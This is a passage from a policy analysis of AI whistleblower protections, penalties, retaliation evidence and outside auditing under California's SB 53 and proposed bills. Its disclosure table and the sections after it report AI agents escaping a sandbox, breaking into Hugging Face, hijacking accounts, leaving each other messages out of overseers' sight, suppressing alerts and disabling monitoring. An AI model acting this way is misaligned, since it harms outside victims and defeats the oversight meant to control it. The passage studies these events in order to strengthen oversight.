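| Secrecy agreements | Cannot prevent covered employees from making protected reports | Do not bind people who make protected reports, if the disclosure was necessary |
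| Arbitration clauses | SB 53 does not ban them | Cannot limit the whistleblower's rights |
| Relatives | Protected only by the general law, for reports of violations | Protected from retaliation at work |
| Penalties | Up to $10,000 per violation | Set by each member state |

### Whether the penalties deter

California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the state's whistleblower protections. SB 53 did not raise this amount. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the fine comes to:

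$10,000 / $500,000,000 = 0.00002 = 0.002%

A large developer that files an internal-use summary late risks a penalty of up to $1 million, while one that dismisses the employee who reported it risks up to $10,000. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is equivalent to $2 for someone who earns $100,000 a year.

LawAI calls the fines "meagre" but acknowledges that a lawsuit by the whistleblower could deter companies more. For example, if a court awarded an Anthropic engineer two years of median pay, the company would owe about $1.1 million, more than 100 times the maximum fine. It would also have to pay its own lawyers and possibly the engineer's. The award would still be only about 0.2% of $500 million in revenue, and the largest developers earn far more than that.

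Publicity may worry companies more than either. OpenAI gave up its exit agreements within days of the first news reports, before any court or regulator ordered it to. The agreements had embarrassed a company that needed to recruit researchers who cared about safety. But publicity only deters a company that expects the dispute to become public. Settlements and arbitration can keep it private, and a whistleblower who needs another job in the industry may also prefer privacy.

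Ganz and Koch think the biggest companies can treat damages as a cost of doing business. They propose fines based on a share of revenue, and criminal penalties for managers who retaliate. A fine of 1% of revenue would be $5 million for the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer. Personal liability might have more effect, because managers who retaliate do not pay the company's fines themselves.

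Beri and Baker also recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty that results from their report, at least as high as the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays. Under SB 53, where the maximum penalty is $1 million, a 30% share would be at most $300,000, little more than half of what the median Anthropic engineer earns in a year. A whistleblower who reported a danger that broke no law would receive nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

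### How often employers retaliate, and how often whistleblowers win

Because AI whistleblowing is so new, the best figures come from other industries. Beri and Baker randomly sampled 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. They used interviews, news reports and academic work to reconstruct what happened to each person. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

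At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers (57%) suffered retaliation, and the share could be as high as 67% because it is unclear whether another three did. Employers unjustly dismissed 20% to 30% of the sample, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57% and helped the careers of 17% to 30%.

These rates may not apply to ordinary employees. The sample contains only well-known people whose reports succeeded, and a dismissal is more newsworthy than a concern that a manager quietly dealt with. On the other hand, the sample leaves out anyone who gave up after the first threat.

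*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found an even higher rate. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. The figure relies on the whistleblowers' own accounts and again excludes people who stayed anonymous.

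Whistleblowers' health can also suffer. Beri and Baker cite Kesselheim and colleagues' 2010 study of 26 people who had reported fraud by drug companies. Half described stress-related problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

Whistleblowers win in court much less often than they suffer retaliation. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions on claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law that protects people who report fraud at listed companies. In the law's first three years, employees won only 3.6% of cases in the initial Department of Labor investigation and 6.5% of those that went on to a hearing.

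These results are relevant to SB 53 because Sarbanes-Oxley has the same burden of proof. Moberly found that many claims failed before the burden of proof could help, because officials decided that the law did not cover the employee or the kind of misconduct they had reported. SB 53 is open to similar disputes over who is a covered employee and what counts as a catastrophic risk. Employers have good reason to settle the strongest cases before anyone rules on them, so the low success rates do not mean that nearly all the other claims were bad. The rates also reflect decisions by federal officials in the early 2000s, and California's courts may be more generous.

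A whistleblower can win a legal case and still end up worse off. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won both of the legal cases he brought. AIWI reports that he received about £10,000 in compensation and is still unemployed. He is one of six named whistleblowers from AI and other technology companies whose cases AIWI has documented. Three of the others founded organisations that try to hold AI companies to account, which suggests that some whistleblowers find new careers, though often outside the companies they know best.

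### What AI company staff expect

Staff have to decide whether to report before they know how a case will end, so their expectations matter as much as the actual rates. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that, when AIWI surveyed employees of frontier AI companies, every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

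The article doesn't report how many people responded or how AIWI found them, and the result means little without this information. If 10 randomly chosen employees had all expressed doubt, up to about a quarter of all staff could still be confident, at the usual 95% statistical certainty. With 100 employees, that share would fall to about 3%. The respondents were probably not a random sample, because people who distrust the authorities may be more willing to answer a whistleblowing group's questions.

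The survey also predates most of what California has done to enforce its rules. Ganz and Koch wrote about the survey shortly after the EU's AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. Since then, California's Attorney General has set up an AI oversight programme and sued OpenAI. Some employees may now be more confident that officials will act, though perhaps not that officials will understand a technical report.

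AIWI's interviews with current and former staff and contractors point to distrust of the companies as well. Many did not know about or understand their employer's internal reporting system, and some suspected that using it would be pointless or even a trap. One former insider said that managers automatically learned which employees had taken training on how to report a problem. If so, employees could attract attention just by learning about their rights.

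AIWI is now running a larger survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. The survey is open to employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI, and covers what stops people from speaking up. Respondents do not have to name their employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI relies on its recruitment methods, checks for contradictory answers, and questions about everyday details that only insiders should know. AIWI has not yet published the results. Anonymity should make it easier for frightened employees to take part, but it will also make it harder for readers to judge how well the respondents represent other employees.

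## How internal problems have come to light so far

Whistleblowers can be the main source of information about internal AI use only if they reveal more than companies, journalists, regulators and other outsiders do. One way to check is to identify who first disclosed each problem that has become public since 2024.

### Who revealed what

The table covers 18 disclosures about AI companies' internal use of their models or their internal safety practices. Some concern the same event, but each gave the public new information. "Insiders through the press" means that journalists relied on current or former staff, or on documents from them. The third column separates what a company did from what its models did.

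| Made public | What became public | About | First public source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable AI sometimes struggled to get computing power | Company | Former employee (Jan Leike, who had co-led the team) |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff's equity | Company | Insiders through the press (Vox) |
| June 2024 | Microsoft tested a search engine in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI | Company | Former employee of OpenAI (Daniel Kokotajlo) |
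| June 2024 | OpenAI's security was allegedly too weak to stop foreign spies | Company | Former employee (Leopold Aschenbrenner) |
| July 2024 | A hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 | Company | Insiders through the press (The New York Times) |
| July 2024 | OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o | Company | Insiders through the press (The Washington Post) |
| February 2026 | OpenAI allegedly released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required | Company | Outside watchdog group |
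| February 2026 | Safety researchers leaving OpenAI and Anthropic warned of risks | Company | Former employees |
| April 2026 | An early Mythos model, asked to escape a sandbox, went on to reach the wider internet | Model | Company (Anthropic) |
| June 2026 | xAI allegedly neglected safety and tried to avoid required testing | Company | Former employee (Devin Kim) |
| July 2026 | AI agents had broken into Hugging Face | Model | Victim |
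| July 2026 | The agents had been loose for days before OpenAI noticed | Model | Insiders through the press (Reuters) |
| July 2026 | The agents had also accessed four other services | Model | Company (OpenAI) |
| August 2026 | Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and some staff had seen them | Model | Company (OpenAI) |
| 2026 | A model for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use | Model | Company (OpenAI) |
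| 2026, after the break-in | Two employees had warned OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring | Company | Insiders through the press (The New York Times) |
| October 2026 | Agents working inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring | Model | Company (OpenAI) |
| November 2026 | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Model | Regulator (California's Attorney General) |

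Current or former staff were the first public source for 10 of the 18 disclosures. They were the source of nine of the ten about companies, but only one of the eight about models. The companies made five of those eight public. This is roughly what one would expect, because many people can see that managers are rushing a test, while the evidence that an agent disabled its monitoring may be in logs that hardly anyone reads.

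The counts are rough. Someone else might choose other cases or group these differently, and four of the eight disclosures about models concern the Hugging Face break-in and the weeks before it. Fifteen of the 18 cases concern OpenAI at least in part. This may be because OpenAI has more problems than its competitors, publishes more about its failures, or has more staff who talk to journalists.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan writes that much of what people know about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reporting, on the page for the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, a bill she introduced in December 2026. The table supports this, although "voluntary" overstates how freely OpenAI disclosed the most important case. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, on 16 July, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) note in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident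 was a warning shot*. Hugging Face had already found the address of an OpenAI server when OpenAI came forward five days later. Cameron (2026) still reported OpenAI's disclosure as a confession, in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*.

Insiders contributed most after the first announcements. OpenAI had said that its security team discovered the activity internally. By 25 July, *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) reported, citing Reuters, that the agent had been free for a week before the company noticed. Days later, OpenAI disclosed the four other services, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. In late August, OpenAI revealed the message boards. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that agents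 had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May.

Establishing what happened took a victim, company insiders, journalists, OpenAI itself and eventually a state investigation. The public might have waited much longer for the first disclosure without Hugging Face, and it would have had only OpenAI's version of the timing for another month if not for the insiders.

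### Public resignations

Some researchers publicly explain why they left without reporting a particular incident. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several researchers responsible for safeguards at leading AI companies publicly quit within a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned in a public letter that the world was in peril and that people and organisations find it hard to act on their values under pressure. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in The New York Times that she had left over advertising in ChatGPT. Neither described an unsafe use of an internal model.

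Outsiders can do little to check such warnings. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, was somewhat more specific at a press conference with California's Attorney General in December 2026. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Adler said basic safety practices could reduce the danger, but "companies largely are not doing them." This claim about internal conduct does not identify which company has skipped which practice. Former employees may have good reason to leave out such details, since SB 53 does not protect people who reveal them to the press.

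General warnings can still influence legislators. Two weeks after the "Right to Warn" letter appeared in June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published its analysis of SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom later vetoed. That analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), begins with a long quotation from current and former employees of frontier AI companies.

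### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The February 2026 allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex did not need an insider at all. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's published framework with the safety report that OpenAI released alongside the model. According to Fortune's coverage at the time, the group reasoned like this:

1. OpenAI had put the model in its "high" category for cybersecurity risk.
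2. For models in that category, the framework requires extra safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.
3. OpenAI released the model without those safeguards, so it broke its own framework.
4. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their frameworks, so OpenAI also broke the law.

OpenAI disputed the second step. It said the safeguards were necessary only for models that combine high cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this autonomy.

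The dispute shows what outsiders can do with a published framework. Nobody had to leak anything or risk a job, and the group could make its case within days of the release. But outsiders could not determine from the published documents whether OpenAI was right about the model's autonomy. An employee who had watched the model work unsupervised for two days would have had much better evidence.

The method also depends on the developer releasing the model. If OpenAI had kept GPT-5.3-Codex for its own staff, it would not have had to publish a safety report, and outsiders would have had nothing to compare with the framework.

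### Reports that stay confidential

None of the 18 disclosures is publicly known to have begun with a report protected by SB 53 or sent through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. This is weak evidence about how often people use either, because the table can include only disclosures that became public. The California Legislature made covered employees' reports confidential, and neither California nor the AI Office has yet published a count of the reports it has received.

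A confidential report could have contributed to one of the cases in the table. For example, an employee might have told California's investigators which records to request from OpenAI, and nobody outside the investigators' office would know.

The table therefore probably understates what insiders do. When a manager cancels a dangerous experiment because a colleague objected, there is usually nothing to make public. But the table also omits most of the problems that companies find through their own monitoring and fix, so it can show who has informed the public but not who catches most problems.

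### Who detects fraud

Researchers know much more about how corporate fraud comes to light, and supporters of AI whistleblowers often rely on that evidence. Ganz and Koch took their figures, 40% for whistleblowers and 16.5% for internal audits, from *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an article by the law professor Sonia Katyal. The same numbers appear in the 2016 *Report to the Nations* by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, and probably originated there.

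For the 2016 report, fraud examiners described 2,410 cases that they had investigated. Tips exposed 39.1% of the frauds, internal audits 16.5% and external audits about 4%. But a tip can come from anyone. Employees supplied 51.5% of the tips, while customers, suppliers, anonymous sources and others supplied the rest. The share of frauds that known employees exposed is therefore only about half of the share for tips:

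0.391 × 0.515 ≈ 0.20 = 20%

The true figure is somewhat higher, because some of the anonymous tips must have come from staff. Employees still exposed more frauds than internal auditors did, but by a much smaller margin than Ganz and Koch suggest.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the examiners studied fraud *against* organisations, such as an accountant stealing from the company. An employer wants its staff to report such fraud, but a company that lets a model work unsupervised to save time may benefit from the practice an employee reports.

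Fraud *by* companies is a better comparison. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied who detected 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees detected about 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%), but other people and organizations detected most. The media and industry regulators each accounted for about 13%.

These percentages leave out undetected fraud. In a later study, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists estimated that only about a third of fraud comes to light. They compared other companies with former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm whose collapse in 2002 forced its clients to hire new auditors. Those auditors had good reason to search the old accounts for problems, and journalists and investors were also watching the companies closely, so any fraud was more likely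 to be found.

### Whether protection and rewards increase reporting

The evidence for rewards is stronger than that for legal protection alone. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, but only 14% in other industries. They attribute much of the difference to the False Claims Act, a federal law that lets people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Healthcare companies receive a lot of government money, so their employees can often use this law. The comparison is not an experiment, and healthcare fraud may also be easier for staff to notice, for instance in false bills.

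The same study found no sign that employees exposed a larger share of frauds after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave them job protection in 2002. That fits with how rarely employees won cases under the law in its first years, since people have little reason to rely on a right that is rarely enforced successfully.

Reducing what a whistleblower stands to lose seems to help. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos used changes in US states' unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. When benefits became more generous, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the federal regulator. This study is one of the more relevant to AI because the complaints concerned dangers, not only dishonest accounting.

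Unemployment benefits are tiny compared with a frontier AI engineer's pay, so the equivalent support for AI company employees would have to be much larger. It could be rules that restore lost equity, or outside funding for legal costs. AIWI already offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers.

Experimental evidence is mixed on whether paying people to report misconduct can backfire. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, in *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), asked more than 2,000 employees how they would react to hypothetical misconduct under different laws. Large rewards made the most difference when people did not find the misconduct morally serious. When they found it serious, a legal duty to report could be enough, and in some cases offering money reduced reporting. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo let laboratory participants report misconduct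 for real money. Rewards increased reporting and did not noticeably weaken people's other motives.

AI safety staff often choose their jobs because they worry about catastrophic risks, so many of them may resemble the respondents who already saw the misconduct as serious. For them, protection against ruin could matter more than a chance at a large reward. Rewards might do more to encourage reporting by staff without safety duties, who may know about a skipped test but not regard it as their problem.

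### How far fraud resembles unsafe AI use

In both cases, the evidence is mostly in internal records that few people read and fewer understand. The company may profit from the conduct, at least for a while, and the staff closest to it depend on the company for their income. These similarities are good reasons to expect insiders to matter at AI companies too.

But fraud usually leaves victims who have lost money and want to know why. Customers, suppliers, investors and journalists can discover it from the outside. Unsafe internal use often has no victim. If a developer lets an unreleased model change its own training code without review and nothing goes wrong, nobody outside the company is worse off or has reason to investigate. The Hugging Face break-in did have a victim, which is how it first came to light.

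Fraud is also a familiar crime, but often no clear rule prohibits an unsafe use of AI. In the invented case of the engineer who sees a 1 in 500 chance of a disaster, colleagues could disagree in good faith about whether there is anything to report.

Finally, fraud investigators study harm that has already happened, so they can add up the losses and decide whether a tip was right. A warning about AI is most useful before anyone is harmed, when it is also hardest to prove. If the company listens and prevents the harm, nobody can show that the warning was correct.

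Insiders could account for a larger share of the discovered cases of unsafe AI use than of fraud, because fewer outsiders are in a position to notice unsafe use. But the total amount that comes to light could still be smaller. The 40% figure can't settle either point, because it measures how known frauds were discovered, and most of those had a victim, broke a clear rule and had already caused a loss.

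Unlike a fraud, which at least one person normally knows about, a model's misbehaviour may go unnoticed by everyone, for example when an agent breaks out of a sandbox. Rewards and protections cannot persuade people to report what they do not know.

### Outside auditors as an alternative

Auditors can inspect a company on a schedule, without waiting for an employee to come forward. They can also ask for records and compare one developer with another, and their jobs do not depend on the manager whose decisions they examine. Most existing AI rules make little use of audits for internal models. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the UK government's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation does not cover internal deployment and is therefore "fundamentally limited". For example, President Trump's June 2026 executive order invited companies to give the federal government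 access to models 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the 30-day timing cannot apply to a model that is never released.

In September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws that create a system for independent verification organisations, which would assess AI models for safety risks, and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a LessWrong forum post, that neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. A company that volunteers for one gets a modest legal benefit. If someone later sues it over harm from its AI, the court can consider the audit, but the audit does not decide the case.

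On 18 September Newsom went further with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He told the state's Government Operations Agency to report by 16 November on whether these changes to the law would be feasible and effective:

- making large frontier developers accept independent verification organisations on site, to carry out regular audits and evaluations;
- having independent organisations verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
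- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works; and
- widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include losses of control like those at OpenAI.

The second proposal would provide an independent check on companies' risk summaries, which OES now lacks. Newsom appointed four outside experts to advise on the recommendations. They included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on AI alignment, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026).

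The order did not itself place an auditor in any company. Moses wrote on 17 November, the day after the deadline, that the recommendations were not yet public. The agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving verification organisations.

Three weeks later, on 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1), which would turn several of these ideas into legal duties. Large developers would have to let state-assigned evaluators work inside the company. All frontier developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, not only before release. They would also have to report losses of control like those of summer 2026 within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. The bill would define large developers as those that spend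 more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, in place of SB 53's revenue test.

A separate bill from State Senator Josh Becker would make frontier developers publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide computing power between safety research and making models more capable. White writes that independent evaluators would verify these reports. The reports could reveal a good deal about internal use, since a company that suddenly shifted most of its computing power to AI-run research would have to disclose the change within weeks.

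Neither bill is law. Moses notes that new California laws usually take effect the following January, so a bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators agree to treat it as urgent. Congress could also intervene first by passing the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties concerning outside audits.

### What auditors could miss

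Financial auditing is a reason for caution. Large listed companies have had to undergo outside audits for decades, yet auditors detected only 10% of the frauds in Dyck, Morse and Zingales' study. The prospect of an audit probably discourages some fraud, but auditors often rely on what the company shows them, and some grow too close to the client. Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's misleading accounts for years.

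AB 1 would reduce that danger by letting the state choose the evaluators. OpenAI invited METR into the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and could remove non-public information from what METR's investigators published. An evaluator assigned by the state would have less reason to please the company. California could also rotate evaluators between companies, since the Arthur Andersen study suggests that new auditors can find what previous ones missed.

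Auditing AI is also much less established than auditing financial accounts. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning about the evaluators' job and its pitfalls, even as California and dozens of countries consider making audits mandatory. Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, likewise conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Evaluators would face the same large volume of records as OpenAI's own staff, and a test they watch may not resemble how employees later use the model.

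### Why the two work better together

Moses ranks better access for outside evaluators as a high priority and stronger whistleblower protection as a low one, reasoning that SB 53's protection is already fairly good. That judgement looks too generous, because SB 53 leaves out many people and dangers. Moses also treats the two as separate projects, although each can make the other more useful.

If an evaluator had worked inside OpenAI in June 2026, they could not have read all the records of the tens of thousands of agents that were about to take part in tests. But two employees already believed that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly. If they had told the evaluator, the evaluator could have asked for a list of unmonitored tests and passed it to the state. The employees would not have had to copy any documents, and executives could not have ended the matter by replying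 that the schedule came first.

An evaluator can also help when employees do not know enough to spot a problem. A member of the team that saw agents leaving notes in May might have thought this was routine. An evaluator who had seen something similar at another company could have recognised the pattern and looked for it in the logs.

Securities enforcement provides some evidence for this combination. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Andrew Call and colleagues compared American cases with and without an employee whistleblower. When a whistleblower was involved, regulators began proceedings sooner, and companies and executives received heavier penalties. This may be because whistleblowers are more common in serious cases, but investigators should also work faster when they know where to look.

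Embedded evaluators could discourage reporting if staff assumed the evaluators already knew about every problem, or if a company told staff to take all concerns to the evaluators instead of to the Attorney General. They could also make reporting safer, because when an evaluator asks many people routine questions, an employee can mention a skipped test without filing a complaint that draws attention.

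For that to work, the law would have to protect the conversation, and SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. The evaluators would need protection as well. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting outside organisations that assess critical risks, and also "duty speech", meaning concerns that people raise as part of their normal work. Otherwise a company could argue that an evaluator or red-teamer who reported a danger was only doing their job, not whistleblowing.
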